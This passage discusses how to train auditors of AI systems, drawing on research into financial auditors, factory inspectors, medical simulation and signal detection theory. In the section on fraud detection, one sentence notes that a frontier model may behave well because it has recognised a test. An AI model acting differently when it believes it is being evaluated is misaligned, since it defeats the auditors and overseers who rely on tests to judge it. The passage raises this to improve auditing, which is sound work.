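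The proposal doesn't settle how many audits a person should complete, or who would assess the first candidates. Staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, several of whom co-wrote it, would be natural choices as the first assessors because they know the work better than almost anyone. But they would also need accreditation themselves, and an outside body should have the final decision. The same paper recommends creating such a body to oversee auditors, with strong representation from outside both the AI and auditing industries.

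It also suggests that this body could check the quality of an audit by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. If the second auditor finds a serious failure that the first one missed, a trainee on the first team can learn from the mistake. Two auditors with the same training might still overlook the same fault, so the second should ideally come from a different background. Repeating audits also takes experienced people away from new audits, so while the shortage lasts, an oversight body could probably repeat only a small sample.

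## How financial auditors learn on the job

Financial auditors must also keep their clients' affairs secret, but their trainees still learn on real audits. A newcomer joins an accounting firm, accepts its duty of confidentiality, and works on audits for several years while more senior colleagues check the results. This apprenticeship is the obvious model for AI auditing, but researchers have studied it since at least the 1980s and found that it works less well than its reputation suggests.

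### How a junior's work gets checked

A financial audit checks whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Junior staff test individual transactions and record what they did in working papers. A senior, usually with a few more years' experience, reads the papers and sends back questions. A manager then reviews the file, and the partner responsible for the audit opinion concentrates on the hardest judgements. If the client is a listed company, a second partner from outside the team usually reviews those judgements too.

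Suppose a junior auditor has to check whether a manufacturer recorded its December sales in the right year. The junior picks 40 sales from the last week of the month, worth £800,000 in total, compares each invoice with the ledger and reports no errors. The senior asks when the goods left the warehouse. The junior then checks the delivery notes and finds that one order, worth £48,000, left on 4 January, so the sale belongs to the following year.

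The manager wants to know if the error matters. It is 6% of the value tested. If the same share of the week's £5 million of sales is wrong, the accounts overstate sales by about £300,000, which is above the team's £200,000 materiality threshold, so the junior has to test more sales. The partner asks whether the sales director's bonus depended on the December figures.

Nobody planted that error, and the senior didn't know about it when asking about the warehouse. The junior learns that an invoice alone can't show which year a sale belongs to, and sees how three more experienced people decide what to worry about. Confidentiality hardly limits what the junior learns here, because everyone who can explain the error is on the team.

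Review can miss problems, though, because a reviewer mostly sees what the junior wrote down. If a warehouse manager says the delivery notes are "all fine" and the junior accepts this without noting it, the file will show no sign of a problem. Time pressure makes this worse. Sweeney and Pierce point to considerable research on how trainees and seniors react when they can't do a job both cheaply and well. Many of these reactions threaten audit quality. For instance, a junior who is behind schedule might sign off a test without finishing it.

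Juniors may also be reluctant to admit mistakes. Wallage and Wright (2022), in *Walking the Talk?*, interviewed Dutch auditors about a tension in how firms treat errors. Firms use detailed manuals and layers of review to prevent errors, but they also recognise that auditors learn from them. A trainee who expects to be blamed has reason to correct the file quietly, which keeps the rest of the team from learning from the mistake.

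### The experience a licence requires

In the United States, certified public accountants (CPAs) hold a state licence. Liger-Burton (2025), in *New CPA Licensure Pathways and CPA Mobility*, sets out three routes to it in the model law that states can adopt. Every candidate must pass the CPA exam and have one of these combinations:

- a graduate degree in accounting and one year of professional experience;
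- a bachelor's degree in accounting, 30 extra college credits and one year of experience;
- a bachelor's degree in accounting and two years of experience.

The new third route lets candidates replace what is in effect a fifth year of study with a second year of work. About 42 states and Puerto Rico had passed laws creating new routes by June 2026, according to CFO Dive's *Tracking CPA licensure paths* (2025, since updated). Rebekah Olson, who heads Maryland's CPA association, told CFO Dive that the change moves more of the responsibility for developing accountants to employers. One graduate student said a three-month internship at an accounting firm felt like a year of education. A new graduate doubted that the shorter degree would prepare people for the exam.

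The experience required for a licence does not have to be in auditing. A graduate starting in Deloitte's tax practice told CFO Dive they hoped to get a licence after a year there. PECB's rules have the same kind of gap, since an AI lead auditor's audit hours apparently do not have to involve AI.

British chartered accountants qualify through a professional institute such as ICAEW, which requires exams and at least 450 days of practical work experience. Trainees usually complete both over three to five years with an approved employer. Some spend that time on tax or corporate finance, so those who want to sign company audit reports need a further audit qualification, which requires experience of audit work.

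Even so, 450 days is about 12 times the 300 hours that PECB requires of a Lead Auditor. A newly qualified chartered accountant with that much experience would normally join an audit as a senior, and a manager and a partner would still check their work.

### What auditors learn from experience

Ordinary accounting errors are common enough to learn from. Researchers examined 152 audits and counted 281 errors that required a change to the accounts, or nearly two per audit, so a trainee who attends ten audits can expect to see quite a few. Many of the errors came from inexperienced client staff or, as in the December example, from recording something in the wrong period.

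Financial auditors seem to learn about errors from experience. Libby and Frederick (1990), in *Experience and the Ability to Explain Audit Findings*, studied how auditors explain an odd figure in the accounts. More experienced auditors could think of more errors that might have caused it, and had a better sense of which errors were common. Knowing which errors are common saves time because an auditor can consider the most likely causes first.

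Tubbs (1992), in *The Effect of Experience on the Auditor's Organization and Amount of Knowledge*, compared 95 people at four levels of experience. Those with more experience knew of more errors, including unusual ones, and thought more about what had caused them, such as which of the client's controls had failed. A junior might remember that the £48,000 order had the wrong date, while a manager would be more likely to remember that warehouse staff didn't tell the accounts department when goods left. Remembering the cause helps the manager at the next client with a warehouse.

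#### Why years of experience predict so little

Years of experience alone are not a reliable measure of an auditor's expertise. Bonner and Lewis (1990), in *Determinants of Auditor Expertise*, gave auditors several audit tasks and measured their general experience, relevant knowledge and ability. More experienced auditors did better on average, but knowledge and ability explained the differences between individuals better than experience did. A well-informed auditor with four years' experience could therefore outperform a colleague with ten. Ashton (1991) studied how well auditors know the frequency and causes of errors, and also found that longer experience did not reliably bring better knowledge.

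Bonner (1990), in *Experience Effects in Auditing*, suggests that earlier studies of experience produced mixed results because many did not account for what knowledge a task requires or when auditors normally acquire it. For example, most auditors learn to count stock in their first year, so someone with 15 years of experience may be no better at it than someone with two. Only a few learn to value complicated financial contracts, and a long career auditing supermarkets would not teach an auditor how to do it.

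One modest study offers some evidence against the view that courses are a poor substitute for on-the-job training. In *Validating Auditors Assumptions*, Hollingsworth tested 96 auditors with roughly two to 19 years of experience and found that the quality of their performance was significantly related to formal training but not to on-the-job training. This might only mean that all 96 had already had plenty of practice at work.

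Related experience can help with a new task. For the dissertation *The effect of experience on the development of knowledge structures*, 60 accountants who ran audit fieldwork judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Auditors of financial firms who had reviewed bank loans were more accurate than auditors of manufacturers who had never done so. Reviewing loans also involves judging whether a borrower will survive. The auditors weren't randomly assigned to these careers, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The result still supports recruiting AI auditors from information security, at least for the parts of the job that resemble security work.

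#### Categories first, cases second

Beginners may also learn little from their early experience because they don't yet know how to sort it. Auditors classify errors mainly by transaction cycle, such as sales or payroll, and by audit objective, meaning what the auditor is trying to establish, such as whether a sale happened or whether it belongs to this year. Bonner, Libby and Nelson (1997) point out in *Audit Category Knowledge as a Precondition to Learning from Experience* that inexperienced auditors lack these categories and usually pick them up slowly at work.

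One experiment tested whether it matters if people learn categories of error before or after they see examples. People who learned the categories before seeing a series of errors became better at judging how often each kind occurred. Teaching the same categories afterwards did not help. Apparently, someone who has seen 50 errors as separate cases can't easily go back and count how many there were of each kind. This is an argument for giving AI auditors a short course before their first real audit, provided that the course teaches the right categories.

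The categories can also mislead auditors. Nelson, Libby and Bonner (1995) note that experienced auditors organise their knowledge of errors mainly by objective (such as recording transactions in the right period), while firms usually organise the planning of an audit by cycle (such as purchases). Suppose an auditor has seen 40 wrong-period errors and 20 purchase errors, with ten errors belonging to both groups. The auditor who thinks in objectives will readily recall that a quarter of wrong-period errors concerned purchases. But to plan the work on purchases, the auditor needs the share of purchase errors that were in the wrong period, which is half. An auditor who confuses the two figures will put too little effort into checking dates.

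#### What can weaken the apprenticeship

The apprenticeship also depends on how a firm organises its work. Westermann, Bedard and Earley (2015), in *Learning the "Craft" of Auditing*, interviewed audit partners about how auditors learn technical skills while working for clients, and how social, economic and regulatory changes have affected that learning. One of the partners' concerns was that juniors get less face-to-face coaching now that much of the review happens electronically. In the December example, a senior who types "obtain delivery note" will get the note, but the junior will probably learn more if the senior walks over and explains why an invoice isn't enough.

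### How rarely auditors meet fraud

Experience teaches much less about fraud, because most auditors seldom see any. Loebbecke, Eining and Willingham (1989) surveyed partners at a large accounting firm, who had worked on far more audits than any trainee, about the serious misstatements and thefts they had come across. Researchers still cite the survey as evidence that an auditor can go through most of a career without encountering a major fraud.

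External auditors also find few of the frauds that come to light. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the latest survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases collected from ACFE members across 143 countries and territories. External auditors were the first to detect only about 2% of these frauds. Tips led to the discovery of 43%, companies' own internal auditors found 15%, and management review found 13%.

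That figure is easy to misuse. Most of the cases involve theft of cash or other assets, often in amounts too small to matter to the accounts as a whole, and only about 6% include financial statement fraud. Some victims may not have had an external auditor. The survey also excludes frauds that an audit deterred or that nobody has discovered.

Still, the same survey shows why routine testing often fails to catch concealed fraud. In 39% of cases the fraudster created false paper documents, and in 33% they altered real ones. Only 11% of cases involved no concealment. If the sales director in the earlier example had forged the delivery note, the junior would have found that the two documents agreed and moved on. A frontier auditor has a similar problem with a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test.

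### How many audits fall short

Regulators inspect a selection of financial audits every year, which gives this profession something AI auditing lacks: regular outside evidence about how well its members do their work. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) publishes the share of inspected audits in which the auditor did not gather enough suitable evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures for the six largest firms:

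| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, the "Big Four", fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. Across all the firms it inspected, including much smaller ones, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% for 2024, down from 46% the year before. Auditors of brokerage firms did far worse, with a rate of 66% in 2025, according to *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults*, a Bloomberg Tax report from June 2026.

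A deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB (2026) makes this point in its report on Deloitte, where inspectors found three of 64 audits deficient. An auditor can fail to check something that turns out to be fine. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so deficiency rates probably overstate how often a typical audit falls short.

#### Doubts about the American improvement

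The fall to 8% in 2025 may be too good to be true. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), an analysis on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calculates that the rate would have been between 14% and 17% if the Big Four had kept improving at their earlier pace. It puts the odds that chance alone produced the drop at 1 in 14,000. So either the audits or the inspections changed.

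EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for its result. The blog suggests that changes at the regulator may explain it instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The timing of the reports is also odd, because the PCAOB dated all four firms' reports on the same day in 2025 but spread them over nine weeks in 2026, with EY's last. This could mean that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its inspectors had proposed. The blog concedes that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process secret, and that there may be a better explanation. It is still a useful warning for AI auditing, where any future inspector of auditors will face the same pressure from a few powerful firms.

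#### British results

The British figures have been steadier. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, inspected 116 audits in its 2025/26 cycle. The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) reports that 79% were good or needed only limited improvements, the same share as the year before. Outside the six largest firms, the share was only 46%, or six of just 13 audits. Across all firms, three audits needed significant improvements, down from ten. These grades are not comparable with the American rates because the two regulators measure different things.

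The British inspectors found the most problems where auditors have to exercise judgement. Nearly half of the inspections that looked at impairment, which is whether an asset is worth less than its value in the accounts, produced a finding. The most common complaint was that auditors had not properly evaluated or challenged the client's assumptions. The FRC also says that when firms look for the causes of poor work, they often find weak supervision, with senior people getting involved too late or being too close to the detail to stand back.

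Almost all of these audits had a qualified accountant in charge, often with decades of experience. Apprentices evidently learn to match invoices more reliably than they learn to tell a finance director that a forecast is unrealistic. That should worry AI auditors, whose work on model behaviour involves a lot of judgement and little routine checking. The trend is also not favourable everywhere. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that regulators' global survey for 2025 found another small rise in the share of listed-company audits with at least one problem.

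### AI and the work juniors used to do

Software is taking over some of the tasks that juniors used to learn from. FRC inspectors increasingly see tools that compare documents such as invoices and delivery notes, and tools that score transactions by risk. They saw only limited use of generative AI on the audits they inspected in the past year. But some firms already use it to carry out audit procedures and write up the results, and the FRC expects firms to rely on it more.

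In the December example, a matching tool would flag the £48,000 order within seconds. The junior would start with the answer and might never learn to ask for the delivery note. But the junior might also see many more errors. If 1% of 5,000 sales are wrong, a sample of 40 has about a 67% chance of containing none of them (0.99<sup>40</sup>), while a tool that checked every sale could find all 50. Trainees could learn a lot from investigating those errors, as long as the firm gives them the time and doesn't automate that work too.

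Audit firms have traditionally been pyramids, with many juniors and a few partners. The FRC reports that some are moving away from this structure and sending more work to teams abroad, who increasingly have to make judgements on complex matters themselves. It also notes that experienced staff are leaving at an elevated rate, which leaves fewer people to coach others. In the United States, CFO Dive cites layoffs at some accounting firms and the growing use of AI as signs that the shortage of accountants may be easing. The new licensing route therefore asks candidates for a second year of experience while some of the work they would once have done in their first year is disappearing.

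Firms are trying several things that could replace the lost practice, although they adopted most of them mainly to fix problems found in inspections rather than because of AI. According to the FRC, they are adding coaching that encourages staff to question what clients tell them, and training on the biases that distort judgement. Some have hired behavioural psychologists. Firms also see live reviews and earlier involvement of senior staff as ways to improve audits, and both would give juniors more chances to hear an expert think aloud. Some firms now look for curiosity when they recruit, partly because they worry that staff will trust automated results too readily.

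These ideas are sensible, but it will take years to find out whether they work. The first people to have learned auditing mainly by checking a machine's output are still juniors. If they are worse at spotting what the machine missed, firms may not notice until those juniors are reviewing other people's work.

### Whether AI auditing can copy the apprenticeship

A financial auditor's knowledge stays useful for a long time because the standards are fairly stable. Accounting rules change, but a manager who learned to check December sales 15 years ago can still teach it today. Management-system auditing could soon be similar, since ISO/IEC 42001 gives seniors and juniors the same text to work from. Frontier auditing is much further from having stable standards. The companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of January 2027 to agree on minimum standards for their own controls.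 A senior frontier auditor can often give a trainee only a personal opinion about whether a test was good enough.

Financial auditors also go back to the same clients every year. A junior normally begins with last year's working papers, which show how somebody else did the job. If last year's team accepted that a customer would pay a £2 million debt, this year's team will find out whether the money arrived. Certification bodies also visit their clients at least once a year, so their trainees can check whether a company fixed its late impact assessments. Frontier AI auditors may return to the same developer, but its models will have changed, and test results from a model replaced six months ago are a poor guide to its successor.

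The comparison is weakest on known types of error. Accountants have had centuries to work out how accounts go wrong, and trainees can learn the categories before they see their first case. Trainees who audit hiring tools for bias can also learn common problems in advance, such as missing data and unrepresentative samples. But nobody can give a frontier trainee a reliable list of the ways a new model might fail, let alone how often each occurs. If Bonner, Libby and Nelson are right that people need categories to learn from experience, frontier trainees may learn less from each audit than accountants do, and they also see fewer audits.

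Review is easier to copy, and certification bodies already have to practise it, but reviewers who understand the work are hard to find. A partner in an accounting firm once did the junior's job and knows where people cut corners. On a frontier audit, the lead auditor may have come from accountancy or security, while the junior may be a biologist testing whether a model gives dangerous advice. The lead can ask whether the biologist kept proper records but probably can't tell whether the test questions were too easy. Such a team needs a second biologist to review the first one's work, but frontier auditing is already short of people.

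Liability gives accounting firms a strong reason to pay for this checking. In Britain, the partner who leads a company's audit signs the report by name. Regulators in both countries can fine auditors for bad work, and clients, or in the United States sometimes investors, can sue them. A partner who might have to defend a file in court will care whether the junior asked for the delivery note. Fear of lawsuits can also make auditors defensive, so that juniors work late documenting harmless points in case an inspector asks about them.

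AI auditors so far face much less legal risk than financial auditors. The Illinois penalties fall on the developer, and California's strongest sanction against an auditor appears to be removal from its registry. Contracts may add some liability, but a small nonprofit could not pay for much of the damage from a catastrophe it failed to foresee. An AI audit firm's main reason to spend heavily on supervising trainees is therefore its reputation, and a competitor that skips the supervision can charge less.

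## Whether skill gained on simulated cases carries over to real work

An AI auditor who has learned on invented cases is useful to a client only if the skill carries over to real audits, which psychologists call *transfer*. Good exercises could partly make up for the shortage of experienced supervisors if transfer is strong, but when it is weak, a trainee can do well on every exercise and still miss what matters at work.

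Transfer involves three questions. The example here is the invented company that launched its chatbot on 3 March but did not write the impact assessment until 20 May.

- *Similar exercises:* would a trainee who has done this case spot a late assessment at another invented company?
- *Different exercises:* would the trainee spot an assessment that is on time but leaves out some of the people the system affects?
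- *The job:* would the trainee spot either fault among 200 files from a real client, when nobody has hinted that there is anything to find?

Medical educators use a similar scale. *Simulation*, an article on training health professionals, describes four stages of competence: "knows", "knows how", "shows how" and "does", the last of which can be tested only in real work.

Nobody seems to have studied any of these questions in AI auditors. The nearest evidence comes from financial auditors, factory auditors and doctors.

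### Experiments on training financial auditors

Most experiments on training auditors answer only the first question. Earley (2001), in *Knowledge Acquisition in Auditing*, taught novices to judge whether a property valuation was reasonable, which depends on how the facts fit together. For example, a high rent is less reassuring if half the building is empty. The experiment compared feedback that explained the right judgement with an exercise in which novices explained the reasoning themselves. Each method helped, and the two together helped more. How much novices gained from the exercise depended mainly on how well they reasoned.

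Learners may not need to practise. In *An efficient method for acquiring auditing procedural knowledge*, learners studied worked examples, in which somebody else solves the problem, and got better at identifying why a company's financial ratios differed from what an auditor would expect. Studying worked examples is cheaper than practice with feedback, but the benefit depended on what the learners already knew.

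*Training auditors to perform analytical procedures using metacognitive skills* (Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman, 2015) comes a little closer to answering the second question because the method it tested isn't tied to one kind of error. Junior auditors were taught to think about unusual evidence by first listing possible explanations without rejecting any, then eliminating those that didn't fit. One group learned both steps, another only the first, and a control group neither. Learning the first step alone led to more and better explanations. The auditors who learned both did better still, and were more likely to think of the correct explanation and choose it.

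Strategic Finance's *Improving Critical Thinking Skills* describes the second step as a check for explanations that cover too much or too little. Suppose a hiring tool selects a third fewer women in June than in May, while the rate for men stays the same. A higher pass mark could explain the drop for women, but it should have lowered the men's rate too, so the auditor would discard or modify that explanation. The article estimates that a basic session takes two hours, and full training with practice and feedback about four. An AI audit course could easily fit that in. But the experiment gave auditors something unusual to explain, so it tested whether they could diagnose a problem, not whether they would have noticed one.

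Few training studies check whether the effect lasts. Carpenter, Durtschi and Gaynor (2011), in *The Incremental Benefits of a Forensic Accounting Course on Skepticism and Fraud-Related Judgments*, tested students on the first and last days of a course on investigating fraud, and again seven months later. They compared these students with others who had taken the usual two audit courses and with a panel of fraud experts. The case involved a company whose bad-debt expense was suspiciously low. After the course, the students rated the risk of fraud higher than they had before it and higher than the other students did. Once they had seen some possible risk factors, their ratings did not differ significantly from the experts'. The improvement was still present at the seven-month test.

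That is encouraging, but the students had enrolled in the fraud course, so they may have been unusually interested in fraud. A higher rating was also the better answer in this case, because the account looked wrong. The trained students generally considered the risk factors more relevant, and the untrained students less relevant, than the experts did. The course may have made its students more suspicious of everything, and a case with a suspicious account can't show whether it did.

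Auditors must also respond well to the risks they recognise. Emory Business' *How do audit seniors respond to fraud risk* (2012) reports an experiment in which audit seniors wrote worse audit plans when the risk of fraud was higher. They had apparently learned that one way to respond to risk is to take a larger sample, but that helps little if somebody has forged the documents.

### Training and results in factory audits

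Better evidence on the third question comes from people who audit factories for labour and safety violations. Raji, Xu and colleagues argue in *Outsider Oversight* (2022) that AI policy has neglected the lessons of audits in other fields, and that auditing a large technology platform can be as complex as looking for human-rights violations in a large supply chain.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing firm carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. It counted the violations in each report, such as child labour, pay below the minimum wage and blocked fire exits. It compared audits of the same factory with one another, so the results don't simply reflect some factories being worse than others.

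Teams recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. They recorded another 0.14 violations for each additional in-house course that their most trained member had taken. These courses taught skills such as interpreting national labour law and detecting a manipulated payroll. Teams also recorded more violations if they had a member with longer service at the firm, though each extra year added less than the one before.

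Other kinds of training made no detectable difference, including training in the standards and protocols of a particular certification scheme, which is the closest equivalent to learning the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001. Graduate degrees didn't have a significant effect either. These results are weak evidence against lead-auditor courses, because Short and colleagues included certification training mainly as a control, and lead-auditor courses teach interviewing and reporting as well as clauses.

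The auditing firm did not assign courses at random, so more motivated auditors may have taken more of them. But it chose teams largely by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, which makes it less likely that the best-trained people went to the worst factories. A statistical check for biased assignment gave similar results. Short and colleagues did not separate courses built on simulated cases from lectures, so their study is evidence that training can carry over to the job, but not specifically that training on simulated cases does.

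It is also unclear what the extra violations were. Nobody knows how many each factory really had, and the count gives a locked emergency exit the same weight as a poorly stocked first-aid box. In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Auditors had certified the factory against a respected labour standard a few weeks earlier, and recording one more violation would have helped those workers only if it concerned the exits.

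Training has a modest effect compared with who pays for the audit. Audits recorded 0.6 fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the buyer did, which would cancel out the benefit of about four courses. AI companies usually pay for their own audits, so changing who hires the auditor may achieve more than improving the courses.

### Medical simulation

Medicine has by far the most research on simulated training. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies with 35,226 trainees, who had practised on mannequins, virtual-reality systems, animals and other substitutes for patients. The review reports effect sizes in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 means the average trained person scored one standard deviation above the average untrained person. The last column of the table converts each effect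 size into a percentage, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| What the studies measured | Studies | Effect size | Share of untrained people whom the average trainee would outscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, usually in a multiple-choice test | 118 | 1.20 | 88% |
| Quality of technique in a test setting | 426 | 1.09 | 86% |
| Quality of technique with real patients | 50 | 0.81 | 79% |
| Results for patients, such as complications | 32 | 0.50 | 69% |

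The first two rows mostly measure performance on exercises similar to the training. Only 58 of the 426 measures of technique came from a different kind of simulation than the one used in training, and the rest generally came from the same simulator. The last two rows cover performance on the job. The effect shrinks as the test gets closer to what patients care about, but each row draws on different studies, so the table doesn't follow one group of trainees from the simulator to the ward.

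These figures are probably too high. The studies compared training with no training at all, and two-thirds of them had no control group and just tested the same people before and after. In the 16 randomised studies of knowledge, the effect was 0.63, about half the figure in the table.

*Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023) is a stricter test because it includes only randomised trials, 59 in all, that compared simulation with traditional teaching on the same subject and tested people outside the simulator. The overall effect was still 0.80. Some of the tests involved real patients, but others were written exams or procedures on animals and cadavers, so the evidence is good on the second question and partial on the third. The tests came immediately after the training, so the result doesn't show how long the skill lasts. For doctors already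 in practice, the estimate was 0.64, but it was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero.

An older review was less positive. *Effective in-service training design and delivery* reports that Sturm and colleagues examined 11 articles in 2008 and could draw only a weak conclusion that skills from simulation carry over to the operating theatre. The evidence has improved since then.

It is less clear how much of this applies to auditing. A trainee who practises putting in a breathing tube knows that the patient needs one, and finds out within a minute whether it is in the right place. An auditor often has neither advantage. The medical studies mostly concern tasks like inserting the tube. Of the 609 that Cook and colleagues reviewed, 158 were about keyhole surgery and only 37 about physical examination, where the trainee has to work out whether anything is wrong. The studies are therefore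 more relevant to an auditor's interviewing technique than to noticing that a document is missing.

### Why people miss rare faults

Simulated cases, however realistic, are much more likely than real audits to contain a serious fault. Psychologists have found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, which they call the *prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see, but people who rarely found one apparently became quicker to conclude that there was nothing there.

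Some of these misses may have been hasty mistakes. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their answers, and an auditor has days to reconsider. But in later experiments, people still often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Wolfe and colleagues (2013) also found the effect in newly trained airport security officers, so it isn't limited to volunteers with little at stake.

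#### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, separates two possible reasons for missing a fault. *Sensitivity* is how well a person can tell a faulty case from a sound one. The *decision threshold* is how much evidence the person needs before acting on a fault. Follow-up experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity changes the threshold but not sensitivity.

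Suppose an auditor reads each client's file and forms an impression of how much seems wrong. On some scale, these impressions average 0 for sound clients and 2 for clients with a serious failure. Each group's impressions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the two averages measures the auditor's sensitivity, usually written d′, so here d′ = 2. The auditor investigates further whenever the impression is above a threshold.

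The table shows what four such auditors would do with 1,000 clients if 20 of them (2%) had a serious failure:

| Auditor | d′ | Threshold | Failures caught, out of 20 | Sound clients investigated, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 2 | 0.5 | 19 | 302 |
| Moderate | 2 | 1.0 | 17 | 155 |
| Relaxed | 2 | 2.0 | 10 | 22 |
| More skilled | 3 | 1.5 | 19 | 65 |

The suspicious auditor and the more skilled one catch the same number of failures, but the suspicious one investigates more than four times as many sound clients. A course in which every case contains a fault would not reveal this difference, because both would score 93%. An auditor who reported a fault in every file without opening any would score 100%. If half of the cases were sound, the more skilled auditor would still score 93%, but the suspicious one would score 81% and the one who opened no files would score 50%.

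A course without sound cases therefore rewards a low threshold, because being too suspicious never counts against a trainee. That trainee is likely to raise many false alarms on the first real audits. After months of finding nothing serious, the prevalence effect may then raise the threshold too far. If it rose from 0.5 to 2, the auditor would go from missing about one failure in 20 to missing ten in 20, despite being no worse at telling faulty clients from sound ones.

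The best threshold depends on how rare failures are and how much each kind of mistake costs. If *p* is the share of clients with a failure, it is:

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm/cost of a miss)]

With d′ = 2, *p* = 2% and misses and false alarms equally bad, the threshold is 2.95, and the auditor would catch only about three of the 20 failures. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1. The suspicious auditor's threshold of 0.5 is right if a miss is about 133 times as bad. That ratio may be reasonable for a frontier audit, where a false alarm may waste a few days' work and a miss could contribute to a catastrophe. For a missing approval date, a threshold of 0.5 would be far too low. A trainer should therefore choose the threshold deliberately and explain it, rather than let auditors absorb one from invented cases that always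 have something wrong with them.

#### Signs of the same problem in auditors

No experiment seems to have tested whether a course full of faulty cases lowers auditors' thresholds. There is some evidence that auditors absorb the frequencies they see in training material. In an experiment by Nelson and colleagues, the frequency of errors in the examples influenced how auditors later divided their hours between parts of an audit, such as sales and purchases, but only when they planned one audit objective at a time rather than one part of the audit at a time.

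Other experiments suggest that training can change the threshold without improving sensitivity. Some international audit firms gave staff a questionnaire that measures how sceptical a person is by temperament, told them their scores, and prompted low scorers to be more sceptical. Saiewitz, Dodgson and Doxey, in *Examining the Impact of Audit Firms' Use of Trait Skepticism Feedback*, tested the effects of the score and the prompt separately. A week after completing the questionnaire, participants examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply did not match the client's record of what the customer owed. Learning their scores made people take more sceptical actions but didn't make their judgements more accurate, which resembles the effect of a lower threshold. The prompt improved accuracy without causing extra work, which looks more like better sensitivity. Questionnaire scores didn't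 predict how sceptically participants behaved.

Enget (2015), in *Indicators of Fraud Detection Proficiency and Their Impact on Auditor Judgments*, used one case with a fraud and one without, which few training studies do. Enget compared the answers of 40 auditors and 10 forensic specialists with those of a benchmark panel. People with fraud certificates were better at assessing the risk of fraud, but they did not make better changes to the audit plan, and on average they planned more work than was needed. Hands-on experience of fraud work was associated with better plans. The sample is small, and people who earn certificates may differ from other auditors in other ways, but this is one of the few studies to compare the two groups on the same case.

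### False threats in real luggage

Screeners may work for years without seeing a bomb, so many airports use a system called threat image projection to counter the prevalence effect. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener flags the bag, a message immediately explains that the threat was artificial; if not, a message reports the miss.

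This makes targets less rare and gives screeners prompt feedback. It also lets supervisors measure performance on the job, at least for threats in the image library. Wolfe and colleagues' 2007 experiments support the general idea. Short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold later, when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

Copying this in an AI audit would be awkward. With the client's permission, a certification body could slip an invented impact assessment into the client's documents, but as soon as the auditor asked about it, a manager would say the company had never written it. It would be easier to test the colleagues who review audit reports and decide on certificates, because they work mainly from the file. Every few weeks, the certification body could give them an invented report with a serious fault, then tell them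 afterwards whether they had caught it. Since the client wouldn't exist, the certification body could also discuss the case with all its trainees.

### Features of simulation that help

*Comparative effectiveness of instructional design features in simulation-based education* (2013) combines 289 medical studies that compared one kind of simulation with another. These are some of its results for trainees' skills, next to what AI audit courses offer according to their own descriptions:

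| Feature | Studies | Effect size | In AI audit courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of varying difficulty | 20 | 0.68 | Rarely mentioned |
| Practice on more than one day | 6 | 0.66 | Yes, though often within a single week |
| Feedback | 80 | 0.44 | Partly, for example through model answers |
| Variety in the patients or conditions | 16 | 0.20, possibly due to chance | Some; GSDC's practice audits cover many subjects |

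For AI auditors, the first and last rows suggest that writing a harder version of a case may be more useful than moving an easy one to a new industry. A trainer could start with two dated documents in a thin folder, then remove one date, then put the folder among 200 files. The evidence for variety is weaker than its popularity suggests, but 16 studies are too few to rule out a benefit, and a trainee who has only seen late assessments has had no practice with incomplete ones.

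*Improving Home Care Safety Among Informal Caregivers Through Immersive Digital Simulation* notes that greater realism doesn't necessarily make simulation more effective. Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook cite evidence that very realistic simulation early in training can make people overconfident. Beginners may therefore learn as well from a plain folder of well-chosen documents as from an elaborate simulated company.

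AI audit courses give some feedback through model answers and trainers' comments on role plays. But a model answer covers only what the trainee should have found. A trainee who investigated harmless details also needs to learn that they were false alarms, and a trainer can point that out only after watching the work or reading the trainee's notes.

The most obvious gap is the lack of sound cases, in which the right conclusion is that nothing is wrong. The course descriptions from BSI, Training Camp and GSDC mention nonconformities to write up but no exercise of this kind. No trial has tested sound cases in auditor training, so the argument for including them rests on signal detection theory and search experiments. They take little work to add. To make the chatbot case sound, the trainer only has to change the date of the assessment from 20 May to 20 February and take the admission out of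 the product owner's script.

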